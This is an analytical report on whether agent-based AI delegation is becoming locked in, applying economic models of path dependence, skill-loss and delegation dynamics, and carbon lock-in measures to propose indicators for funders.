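# Indicators of whether AI interaction paradigms are locked in

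## What it means for an AI interaction paradigm to be locked in

An interaction paradigm is the prevailing way a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system divide work. Most people first used modern AI as a chat assistant, typing questions into ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and reading its answers. Since late 2024, AI companies have promoted agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal and use software tools to carry out many steps with little or no human input between them. People can also use AI as an augmentation tool, which is designed to leave the thinking and deciding to the person and help them do both better. Since 2025, investment, software standards, company workflows and laws have increasingly focused on agents. The question of lock-in is whether anyone could still change that, and how difficult that would be.

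### One budget, done three ways

Suppose the manager of a food bank has to prepare next year's budget.

A user asks a chat assistant how to forecast donations, pastes in last year's totals and gets back a draft table with some explanation. She copies the parts she likes into a spreadsheet and returns with the next question. She alone keeps track of which figures are final and what is still missing. *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (Wang and Lu, 2025) identifies this as the weakness of chat, because the conversation flattens the structure of the task and so usually breaks down as the work gets longer or more complex.

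With an augmentation tool, she builds the budget herself. When she enters an 8% rise in donations, the tool shows that donations have never risen more than 5% in a year, and it marks the other lines that depend on the figure. It also shows the budget with and without the city grant, side by side. She decides what to cut, and at the board meeting she can defend every line. The nearest common product is what Wang and Lu call a copilot, an assistant inside an existing program. The match is loose, because a copilot could also fill in the whole table at one keystroke and leave her very little to think about.

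With an agent, she asks for a budget with a deficit under 2% and goes to lunch. The agent opens the accounting system, downloads the records, writes code to project income, picks its assumptions and produces a finished document. Wang and Lu complained that, as of mid-2025, users rarely saw the reasons for an agent's decisions and could not revise a step while the work was under way.

There are gradations between getting an AI system's help with a task and handing the task over to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the user's role. As an operator, a manager preparing a budget does the planning and calls on the system for help. As a collaborator, she splits the budget lines with it and can take over its share at any time. As a consultant, she answers its questions about her preferences while it does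 the planning. As an approver, she hears from it only when it needs a password or a signature on something consequential. As an observer, she can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. Augmentation roughly corresponds to the operator and collaborator roles and delegation to the approver and observer roles, while the consultant role is a border case.

The essay takes a single request, for a research report, through all five levels with the same model and tools to show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. This matters for lock-in because if more capable models automatically led to delegation, there would be no choice of paradigm to lose. The essay concedes that capability influences autonomy, and nobody would delegate a whole budget to a system that can't do arithmetic. But a model that can prepare the budget alone can also question the manager's assumptions,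 so someone still has to decide which of the two products to build.

### Path dependence, lock-in and the price of leaving

Path dependence means that early, sometimes accidental, choices influence which options remain attractive later. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* works through the standard example, the width of railway track, or gauge. George Stephenson had used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the first modern railways. Over half of the world's railway routes now have it, although engineers have mostly favoured broader gauges. The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because new wheels and track must fit those already in use, and because each railway gains by matching its neighbours. Economists call this last effect increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

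Lock-in is a stronger condition than path dependence because an alternative cannot displace the established option without an outside push, even if many people would prefer it. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, describes a locked-in system as having entered a region from which "it cannot escape except through the intervention of some external force, or shock". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the same distinction when discussing AI risk, using path dependence to explain how a trajectory is set and lock-in to explain how a choice becomes hard to reverse. David adds that people can lock themselves into the best option available, so the term describes how hard an option is to leave, not whether leaving would be wise.

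A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover by changing course, such as the fee the food bank paid a consultant to set up its agent. Sunk costs can keep old equipment in use, because the owner pays only to run it but would have to pay the full price of a replacement. Puffert regards this as the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. The effect is even weaker when the asset is redeployable, meaning it would keep most of its value under a different paradigm. For example, the records that the food bank tidied up for its agent would be just as useful in a spreadsheet tool.

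A switching cost is what an adopter would have to spend or give up in order to move. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer must duplicate for a new one, such as the hours spent learning a software package. Klemperer is describing a change of seller, which can be easy even when a change of paradigm is hard. A food bank that delegates its budgeting to an AI agent might switch to another company's agent in an afternoon, if both plug into the same accounting software, and still be years away from drawing up its own budget. Klemperer recommends compatibility because it makes suppliers easier to leave, but it could also make delegation harder to leave, since each shared connection makes agents in general more useful to the next adopter.

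Some economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish durable choices that do no harm, choices that look bad only in hindsight, and choices that people could have known were inferior and could feasibly have avoided or corrected. They count only the last kind as a market failure, and expect it to be rare because whoever organised the escape could profit from it. On their account, staying put is no mistake if switching would cost more than it brings. David replies that a hasty early choice may itself have created the switching cost, which someone could have avoided by acting sooner. He wants governments to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would, until people know more about what they are choosing. Whichever side is right about how often lock-in does harm, judging a particular case requires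 an estimate of what it would cost to leave.

### Dominance is something else

Market share gives no such estimate. The food bank could use an agent for every budget and still stop next quarter if it has kept its spreadsheets and a bookkeeper who understands them. A museum that uses agents for a third of its budgets would find it harder to stop if it has let its finance officer go and signed a contract with an auditor who accepts only the agent's logs.

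*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes the turn to chatbots as one of the sharpest moves toward a single interaction paradigm in recent computing history, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together reaching billions of monthly users by late 2025. It warns that capital and talent have concentrated in chatbots and that alternatives have become harder to reach. Yet *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how OpenAI's agent Codex is used, found that inside OpenAI, Codex had largely replaced business use of ChatGPT little more than a year after the agent's release in April 2025. So at one company, at least, a dominant paradigm was easy to leave. But OpenAI builds the replacement, and its staff moved in the direction the whole industry was pushing. A move from agents back to tools that leave the work with people would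 lack that industry support.

The two papers also disagree, in effect, about which paradigm is dominant. Critics writing in mid-2026 still named chat. They have a case if dominance is measured by number of users, and chat is hard to separate from agents because many agents take their instructions in a chat box.

### Closed to whom?

The window is the period in which a challenger could still change which paradigm prevails, so when it closes depends on the challenger's resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that making augmentation tools the normal way to do financial work would cost $20 million today but $2 billion in three years, once firms have reorganised their departments. A foundation with $30 million could pay for the change now but not in three years, while a government could pay for it at either date.

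Governments also have means that foundations lack. Much of the difficulty of leaving a shared arrangement lies in getting everyone to move together, and a rule or a large public purchase can move many adopters at once. David, borrowing a distinction from the economist Oliver Williamson, separates remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need public authority. He reports finding no claim in the literature on path dependence that a public remedy is wholly infeasible, though one may not be worth carrying out. A claim that the window for change has closed should therefore specify for whom it has closed. The window can also reopen. In David's example, microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s, undermined the regulation of American telephony, which had itself developed through path dependence.

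### Why contest delegation, and why not

Contesting the paradigm means trying to make something other than delegation to agents the normal way to use AI. Making agents safer is a different project, though the same arguments often support both.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for limiting agents' autonomy. It grades systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to call, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance, and control has passed from the human to the system. The paper draws benefits and risks from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and research, and sorts them under values such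 as accuracy, privacy and safety. It finds that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with every step up the scale. An agent with access to more systems can do more damage when it errs or when an outsider hijacks it. The paper cites a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and the error was found only because people checked one warning system against another.

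This argument is based on the structure of such systems and includes no measured rates of harm. It also applies to only some kinds of delegation. Mitchell and colleagues find that usefulness and efficiency can also grow with autonomy, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, to fully autonomous ones. They might accept an agent that drafts the food bank's budget within fixed limits and waits for a signature. Someone who wants the manager to keep doing the budget herself needs further reasons, such as the worry that people lose skills they stop using.

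The argument against contesting delegation is that users and firms choose it and it works. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This pattern suggests that delegation works, since people do not usually hand a day's work to a tool that keeps failing them.

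Still, the authors all have ties to OpenAI, which sells Codex, and they describe adoption outside the company as lower and more uneven. Among consumers, TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use by customers of the three companies. Those companies have their own interest in the matter, since an agent that books a ride or a room stands between them and the customer. Heavy use at a firm also may not be its employees' choice, as Ghosh and colleagues describe workplaces that reward staff for using AI heavily whether or not the results improve.

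The deeper disagreement is over whether people's choice of an option shows that it is better than the alternatives, and usage figures cannot settle it. Where returns increase with adoption, people may sensibly choose what others have chosen, even though they would have been as happy, or happier, if everyone had chosen something else. Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that if an alternative were clearly better, someone would already be making money from it.

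### Five layers

The parts of an AI interaction paradigm can lock in separately, rather than all at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* lists sunk costs, coordination effects, organisational routines and governance arrangements among the sources of lock-in. For AI, these suggest four layers: model training, software standards, company workflows and law. Personal habits are a fifth layer, separate from company workflows because employees take their habits to the next job.

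Model training can entrench delegation through reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model learns by trial and error on automatically graded tasks. If the grader rewards only finished work, a model earns no reward for asking a question that makes the manager reconsider. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly criticizes the tests researchers use, which score how well an agent completes tasks on its own and so probably steer research toward automation. A handful of AI companies could reverse this by retraining models in new environments, but almost nobody else could.

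Standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, persist because a firm gains little by abandoning them on its own. But an augmentation tool can use the same connections, so a settled standard does not necessarily shut it out. Workflows become harder to reverse in each firm as managers remove human approval steps (the points at which a person must agree before the system's work takes effect) and then redesign jobs without them. To undo that, a firm has to hire and retrain. Habits change less noticeably. Ghosh and colleagues expect people who rely on ready-made answers to gradually lose both the skill and the wish to work things out, and a manager who has not built a budget for four years may find that she no longer can. Laws are slow to write and repeal, but a legislature can release every firm in a country from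 a legal requirement on the same day.

The order in which these layers lock in can vary, but each makes the others harder to change. For example, a firm that wants its staff to think through their own budgets again will make little progress if every model on sale has been trained only to finish the job without them.

### Four tests for any sign of lock-in

Plenty of statistics look as if they bear on all this. Four questions sort them.

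1. Does the sign single out agents, or only AI in general? A data centre can serve chat, augmentation tools and agents alike.
2. Does it track the cost of reversal? The number of firms using agents is a measure of dominance. The number that could no longer do the work without them would be a measure of lock-in.
3. Does it move before lock-in or after? A sign that moves only afterwards may be accurate and still reach a challenger too late.
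4. Does its source have a stake in the answer? Sellers of agents gain if buyers think the matter settled, and people raising money to contest the paradigm gain if it looks urgent but still open.

The fivefold growth in Codex users measures the use of agents specifically, which most AI statistics do not. It doesn't show how hard it would be to reverse that adoption, because a new user may have given up every other way of working or may only be trying the tool. The number of users rises early, since people must adopt a tool before they can depend on it, but many products grow quickly without locking anyone in. The figure also comes from the seller. The near-zero use that TechRadar describes comes from interested parties too, but it is more informative about the difficulty of reversal. Customers who never adopted agents have nothing to switch back from, while those who did may or may not be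 able to leave.

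## What models of lock-in say should be measured

A sign of lock-in is worth collecting only if it tracks how hard a reversal would be. Economists have a small model of where that difficulty comes from and how fast it grows. Arthur (1983) set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. According to IIASA, the work took six years and 14 rewrites to reach a journal, so economists usually date the model to 1989. The journal version has been cited over 13,000 times, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

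### Arthur's model in numbers

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each picks whichever option is worth more to them at that moment and never switches. Half are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who naturally prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen option a little better for later adopters, for instance because its makers learn from seeing it in use.

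Let A be agents and B augmentation tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that an R-adopter values A at 10 and B at 7, that an S-adopter values them the other way round, and that every earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. If nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, the choice looks like this:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 7 + 0.1 × nB |
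| S-adopter | 7 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

At first, R-adopters choose A and S-adopters choose B, each following their own preference, so A's lead, nA − nB, rises by one when an R-adopter arrives and falls by one when an S-adopter does. Because the two types are equally likely to arrive, the lead follows a random walk. S-adopters switch to A once 7 + 0.1 × nA exceeds 10 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A's lead exceeds 30. In general, this threshold is the strength of the S-adopter's preference (here 3) divided by the value that each earlier adopter adds (0.1). Beyond it, both types choose A, and the lead grows with every arrival from then on. Likewise, if B's lead exceeds 30, both types choose B.

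With these figures each option has an even chance of winning, and only the order in which people arrive decides the winner. Arthur's imagined observer, who knows every value in the table, still can't predict it. By the standard formula for such random walks, it takes 961 adopters on average before one side has a lead of 31. The market therefore stays open for a long time and then locks in within a few arrivals. Tastes are the same after lock-in as before, so half of the newcomers would still prefer B if the two options had equal followings.

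### The cost of moving the next adopter

Suppose A's lead has reached 50. A is then worth 2 more than B to an S-adopter and 8 more to an R-adopter. A foundation that wants them to choose B would have to pay the S-adopter just over 2 and the R-adopter just over 8.

If the foundation pays only the S-adopters, who are cheaper to persuade, every S-adopter takes B, every R-adopter takes A, and the lead stays at around 50. The foundation would pay 2 to every second newcomer indefinitely without getting closer to its goal. To shrink the lead, it has to pay R-adopters as well. If the two types arrive in turn and the foundation pays each of them just enough to choose B, it takes 80 adopters and a total of 171 to bring B to the point where it wins unaided. Doubling the initial lead to 100 more than triples the cost, to about 549. If the money runs out when A's lead has fallen to 35, the next arrivals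 all choose A again and the progress is lost. Arthur describes the same difficulty for governments that try to keep two such options in balance, finding that small subsidies fail to revive the loser and large ones drive out the winner.

Market share does not show how much it would cost to move the next adopter to B. A lead of 50 for A is a 75% share after 100 adopters and a 52.5% share after 1,000, but moving the next S-adopter costs 2 in both cases. A could also have a 75% share after only 20 adopters, with a lead of 10, and S-adopters would still choose B without being paid. The indicator should therefore be the cost of moving the next adopter. For AI, that might be the discount at which a firm about to buy an agent would take an augmentation tool instead. An average across firms would be misleading, because moving the firms that need small discounts only keeps the lead from growing, and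 whether it shrinks depends on the firms that need large ones.

Adopters in the model never switch, so its prices apply only to newcomers, and moving a firm that already has agents would cost extra. The model also assumes that the benefit of having more adopters grows without limit. Arthur notes that if this benefit levels off, the two technologies can share the market. In the example, if earlier adopters could add at most 2 to an option's value, they could not outweigh an S-adopter's preference of 3, so no lead would cause lock-in. Anyone measuring the benefit of joining the majority should therefore also check whether it is still growing.

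### Would someone profit from the escape?

Adopters in Arthur's model can't wait, don't look ahead and face no seller who sets prices. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the bad outcomes depend on these assumptions. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. The first covers harmless choices, the second covers choices that look bad only in hindsight, and the third covers avoidable mistakes.

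Liebowitz and Margolis test their argument on a simpler example of Arthur's in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster as people join. The first adopter chooses A, as does everyone after, and B never gets enough adopters to become the better choice. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the outcome depends on what the adopters know. If they know how the payoffs grow and expect many others to join, they can foresee that B will be better and choose it together. If nobody knows, the mistake is of the second degree. It is of the third degree only if somebody knows that B is better and yet finds no way to make money from it. An owner of B could lose money on the first customers and earn it back from later ones, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district. Since B creates more value in the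 end, its owner can afford to outbid A's.

Much of this argument is aimed at the QWERTY keyboard, the most famous case in the field. David's 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* held that typists were stuck with an inferior keyboard because nobody trained on the rival Dvorak layout while Dvorak machines were rare, and the machines stayed rare because nobody trained on them. Puffert lists David's conditions for this kind of process: parts that have to fit together, investments that are hard to undo, and benefits that grow with use. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that earlier events shaped later ones. They object to the stronger claim, which David repeated, that retraining on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of starting, because an employer who could recover the cost that quickly would have had good reason to pay it. They also dispute David's account of the history.

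Arthur's working paper considers giving pioneers a right to compensation from later users. Latecomers can get around a right that covers only a narrow design, while a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, stops others from exploring. This problem is acute for augmentation. A company that owns a budgeting tool can't own the practice of leaving decisions to the person, so a rival could copy that practice as soon as the company had paid to make it popular.

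The remediability test is another weakness. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting everyone to move together like any other cost, so if coordination is too expensive, staying put is efficient by definition. That may be the right standard for deciding whether a market has failed, but it doesn't help a funder, whose purpose may be to pay for the coordination. David's reply that an earlier and cheaper intervention could have avoided the cost also still stands. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of 2 and 8, but it does add a reason to look for companies or investors with enough of a stake in augmentation tools to lose money on early customers. If several such sponsors are spending heavily, the market may be less stuck than the lead suggests.

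### How a locked-in market comes loose

Arthur says more about how markets become locked in than about how they escape. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) study escape in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*. In their simulations, lock-in usually survived even when they changed the benefit each adopter adds by orders of magnitude. By the threshold formula, cutting that benefit from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 30 to 300, so a market with a lead of 5,000 is still locked in. When they did force a change, the market usually switched entirely to the other technology.

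Some models of lock-in imply that breaking out requires a third selection mechanism, where a selection mechanism is a process that determines which options survive. Lock-in arises when two such mechanisms, the market and the technology, keep reinforcing each other because people buy what works best and what people buy gets improved. The third, such as political decision-making or a company's strategy, has to select on other grounds, because the lock-in holds if it merely follows the other two.

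The condition itself comes from a model of two linked quantities, x₁ and x₂, which stand for the two coupled processes:

dx₁/dt = −a·x₁ + D·(x₁ − x₂) + c

dx₂/dt = −a·x₂ + D·(x₂ − x₁) + c

Both quantities grow by a constant c and decay at rate a, while D sets how strongly a difference between them amplifies itself. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between them changes at the rate (2D − a) times its present size. Any gap therefore closes if D is less than half of a, but if D is more than half of a, even the smallest gap widens and the coupling breaks. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff interpret D as diffusion, the spread of a technology into wider use, and infer that success can undermine the conditions of a lock-in. Their example is the DVD, which grew partly because it could store data and then replaced videotape. But they offer no way to measure D or a in a market, so the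 condition is hard to use as an indicator. The equations also describe only the loss of balance, which may be followed by a new lock-in.

Their other proposal is easier to apply. In one simulation they set S-adopters' benefit from other adopters to zero whenever A's share passed two thirds. S-adopters then went back to the technology they preferred, and the market always returned to a balance between the two. A milder version is compatibility, which lets one option benefit from the other's adopters. Suppose each adopter of an agent adds 0.1 to agents and 0.08 to augmentation tools, because both use the same software connections, and the reverse holds for adopters of the tools. Each adopter then gives their own option a net advantage of only 0.02, which raises the threshold from 30 to 150. A shared standard like MCP could therefore delay lock-in to agents, provided that augmentation tools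 use it.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff suggest that governments buy the losing technology early, or require a dominant company to publish its source code. They also expect lock-in to be easier to prevent in large markets, because a given lead is a smaller share of the total and newcomers can hardly tell who is ahead. This is hard to reconcile with Arthur's model, in which the absolute size of the lead matters and the size of the market does not. Their expectation would hold if people joined whichever side looked more popular. Published usage figures would then affect the outcome, and a challenger would have reason to care how the press reports them.

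### Getting locked in alone

Arthur's adopters are stuck because of one another. A person can also get stuck alone, by losing the skill needed to go back. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI system. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is flawless work. The share of tasks she delegates is p, and the AI system's skill is θₐ. Two equations describe how she changes:

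dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the tasks she does herself raise her skill, especially when she still has much to learn. The tasks she delegates let it decay at a rate set by Δ. In the second, she compares her results with the AI system's and delegates more whenever hers fall further short of flawless. The squared terms measure these shortfalls, and κ is the speed at which she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

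If p never changed, there would be no lock-in. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegated a fifth of her tasks would end up at a skill of two thirds wherever she started, and someone who always delegated half would end up at one third. Once delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. She either works alone at full skill, or delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who start close together but on opposite sides of it end up far apart.

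For a person exactly as skilled as the AI system, the boundary is p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). If the food bank manager and the system both have a skill of 0.5, with Δ still at 2, she ends up delegating everything when she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold falls to a ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a stronger AI system lowers the boundary at every level of human skill, so some people who would have kept their skills with a weak system lose them with a strong one.

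They also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI system eventually does worse than she would have done without it, even when it helps at first. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a person who practises without AI keeps improving until her work is flawless, and so eventually overtakes any imperfect system. If the system were better than any person could become, delegation would keep producing better work, though she would still lose the skill and with it the ability to stop using the system. The proof therefore has little bearing on tasks where AI systems already surpass the best human experts.

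The finding that there are two outcomes seems more robust. Huang and Vishnoi varied the model, for example by letting people learn from the AI system's output. People who delegate everything then had some skill instead of none, but the trap remained. These checks rely partly on simulations rather than full proofs. One possible remedy is to make delegation slightly less attractive to the manager, for example through an employer's rule that adds friction. In the model, this moves the boundary in her favour because she looks only at today's results and gives her own skill no weight.

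Arthur's model and Huang and Vishnoi's model imply that a funder should measure different things. In Arthur's model, how hard it is to reverse a choice depends on what other people have chosen, so a person living alone could never be locked in. Huang and Vishnoi model a single manager, who can become locked in without anyone else being involved.

### Staying while the payoff falls

In Arthur's model, each new adopter makes the winning technology better. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people can be locked into delegating to AI even as it serves them worse. Hila describes five ways to use an AI system. At one end is reflective augmentation, in which people use its output to test their own reasoning and accept a conclusion only after reconstructing the argument for it. At the other is instrumental delegation, in which they accept the output unless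 an error is obvious. In between are checking every result, taking turns with the system to work towards a result, and checking only when the stakes are high. People move between these according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how tiresome they find the checking.

The payoff from delegating when n people delegate is:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from doing as others do. The new element is that P falls once n, the number of people who delegate, is large enough, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge. The overall payoff falls when the quality lost with each new delegator, divided by C, is greater than r.

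Hila gives no numbers and no matching equation for people who check, so it has no alternative that people could be locked out of. An invented example supplies both. In a profession of 200 people, delegating takes one hour and yields work of quality 10, which falls to 6 once everyone delegates. Careful checking takes four hours and yields quality 28, or 7 per hour. Each colleague who works the same way adds 0.01, so the total is about 2 when everyone does.

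| One person | The other 199 | That person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | Check | 10 |
| Checks | Check | 9 |
| Delegates | Delegate | 8 |
| Checks | Delegate | 7 |

Whatever the others do, each person gains 1 by delegating. So everyone delegates and gets 8, although they would all get 9 if they all checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off, and Hila uses it to describe delegation in general. The first person to delegate got 10 and the last gets 8, but nobody has a reason to stop. Satisfaction with agents could therefore decline for years without any users leaving, so a funder could not take the decline as a sign that the market was opening up.

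If quality in the example fell below 5, a lone checker would do better than the crowd, and people would start to leave the trap. Hila likewise allows that lock-in to delegation can become unstable when undetected errors pile up, and describes two other possible outcomes: a lasting minority keeps checking, or institutions change the payoffs with audits, penalties and disclosure rules.

The argument depends on quality falling as more people delegate, which Hila asserts but does not test. Better AI systems might raise quality faster than careless use lowers it. If customers can tell whether a human has checked the work, they may also pay more for checked work, and Liebowitz and Margolis expect someone to find that kind of profit. A price premium for human-checked work would be evidence against this form of lock-in.

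### Quantities to look for

Some of these works name their measurable quantities outright, and in others they follow from the argument.

- **Arthur:** the lead of one option over the other in numbers of adopters; the value that each earlier adopter adds, and whether it is levelling off; how strongly each type of adopter prefers its favourite. Together these give the cost of moving the next adopter.
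- **Liebowitz and Margolis:** what adopters know about later payoffs, and whether anyone owns enough of the alternative to subsidise its first users.
- **Dolfsma and Leydesdorff:** the lead at which people abandon their own preference; how much of the leader's advantage rivals can share through compatibility; whether a government or large buyer is choosing on grounds of its own.
- **Huang and Vishnoi:** the share of tasks a person delegates; her error rate without AI, on tasks picked at random, since people choose for themselves what to delegate; the AI system's error rate on the same kind of task; how fast her skill and her delegation change.
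- **Hila:** users' trust, the errors they notice and the effort of checking; the quality of finished work as delegation spreads; the rules on disclosure and audits.

Huang and Vishnoi also say their mechanism would be in doubt if a person's position relative to the boundary didn't predict her later skill, if early reliance made no difference among people of equal initial skill, or if better AI systems didn't move the boundary. Usage logs and experiments could test all three conditions, but Huang and Vishnoi's worked example uses made-up data, and Hila uses no data.

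Without data, a model can show that lock-in would follow from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI agents or how close the threshold is. In Arthur's example, the threshold is a lead of 30 if each adopter adds 0.1, and 3,000 if each adds 0.001. If adopters add nothing, there is no threshold. The number of people using agents could be growing equally fast in all three cases.

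## How lock-in was measured in earlier technologies

Nobody yet knows how much each new user of an AI agent makes it more appealing to the next. Older technologies have longer records, which researchers have used to measure lock-in or the period before it. The most detailed method comes from climate researchers, who worry that a power station built today will burn coal for decades.

### The cost of retiring a coal plant early

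Erickson (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, a paper in the journal Environmental Research Letters, scored the world's main energy-using equipment on four indicators:

1. How long the equipment usually lasts.
2. How much excess carbon dioxide it commits the world to. If a country builds two identical coal plants a year when a low-carbon path allows for one, the excess each year is one plant's emissions over its whole life.
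3. How high a carbon price would have to be before owners retired the equipment early.
4. How much larger its market share would be in 2030 on a high-carbon path than on a low-carbon one. Coal power had 44% of the market on the first path and 23% on the second, a ratio of 1.9.

Both paths are scenarios from the International Energy Agency. One continues the trends of the time, and the other limits warming to 2°C.

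The carbon price measures what it costs to undo a commitment. The money spent on building a coal plant is a sunk cost, so Erickson compares the full cost of a replacement with only the running cost of the existing plant, which is mostly fuel. Per unit of output, the break-even price is:

carbon price = (full cost of the replacement − running cost of the existing plant) ÷ emissions avoided

Suppose, with invented figures, that wind power costs $65 per megawatt-hour in total, and that a coal plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A carbon price of $30 per tonne would then be enough to close the plant. If the plant had not yet been built, construction would add, say, $25 per megawatt-hour to its cost, and a carbon price of $5 would be enough to prevent it. Erickson also allows for replacements getting cheaper. For a coal plant that lasts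 40 years, the comparison uses the expected cost of wind power 20 years later.

Three kinds of equipment stood out:

| | Excess emissions from purchases in 2015–2030 (billion tonnes) | Carbon price needed for early retirement (per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 200 | about $30 |
| Gas power plants | 25 | $20 |
| Cars with combustion engines | 14 | over $1,000 |

Coal plants were among the worst risks because they last 45 years on average and accounted for about three quarters of the excess emissions. Cars wear out much sooner, but retiring them early would cost over thirty times as much per tonne as retiring coal plants early. Erickson points out that it would be cheaper to buy efficient cars in the first place.

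The same calculation works for a firm that already uses agents, a case that Arthur's model leaves out because its adopters never switch. Suppose the food bank's agent costs $4,000 a year to run, and an augmentation tool would cost $9,000 a year, including the manager's extra hours and retraining. Somebody would have to offer the manager $5,000 a year to switch. But if she is about to replace the agent anyway, waiting until then to make the offer is probably cheaper, because a new agent would have its own set-up costs.

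AI companies replace models within months, so how long the software lasts may matter less than how long the job built around it lasts. The environments used to train the models may have a different lifespan than either.

The measure of excess emissions is harder to apply to AI. Climate researchers have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, and can use a warming limit to calculate how many tonnes are too many. There is no agreed limit on how much work people should hand to agents, so a funder would have to choose one. That choice would matter a great deal, since Erickson warns that even the carbon results depend heavily on the scenarios compared. Ranking assets requires no such limit. *Carbon Lock-in Curves and Southeast Asia* (2022), from the University of Oxford's Smith School, ranks current and planned assets by the future emissions each one commits its owner to. A funder could similarly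 rank contracts and redesigned departments by how many years of delegation each one commits a firm to.

The market-share ratio measures dominance and has all the weaknesses of such measures. Erickson uses it as a simple proxy for political influence, research spending and consumer habits, and suggests that studies with a more local focus measure these directly, for example through campaign contributions or research funding for each technology. Both figures would be worth collecting for AI.

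Coal's later history is a partial check on the scores. Coal supplied around 40% of the world's electricity from the 1970s to the mid-2010s, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'*. By 2025 its share had fallen to 33%, just below that of renewables, according to Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026). So one of the technologies with the worst scores lost share within ten years, and a share of 44% by 2030 now looks unlikely. Yet 2025 was the first year since 2020 in which the amount of electricity from coal fell. Coal lost share mainly because other sources met new demand, while most existing plants kept running. Agents could lose their lead in the same way if new firms chose something else while firms that already depend on agents kept using them.

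### How long technologies take to get established

A second line of research measures the length of a technology's formative phase, the early period before takeoff when inventors try out designs, the first markets appear, and suppliers and rules develop around the technology. This phase is the nearest historical counterpart to a challenger's window. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) covers 16 technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones.

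Bento and Wilson considered three starting points: the first working prototype, the first commercial use and the first product its makers went on to produce in series. They chose the last. The end could be the year the technology reached a tenth of its eventual total sales or capacity, the year single units reached a tenth of their eventual maximum size, the point when the number of manufacturers peaked or collapsed, the year costs fell most steeply, or the year 2.5% of potential adopters had the technology. They preferred the 2.5% mark, which comes from a standard theory of how innovations spread and is meant to capture the most adventurous buyers.

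| | First produced in series | 2.5% of potential adopters | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 1717 | 1802 | 85 |
| Cars | 1888 | 1911 | 23 |
| Jet aircraft | 1952 | 1959 | 7 |
| Electric bicycles | 1970 | 2005 | 35 |
| Wind power | 1977 | 1992 | 15 |
| Mobile phones | 1979 | 1993 | 14 |

The formative phase averaged 22 years across all 16 technologies, but this figure depends heavily on the markers used. The average rises to 75 years when measured from the earliest possible start to the latest possible end. For natural gas power, the 2.5% mark falls in 1928 and the unit-size mark in 1943. *Formative Phase and Spatial Diffusion of Energy Technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2013), an earlier draft, favoured a marker based on unit size.

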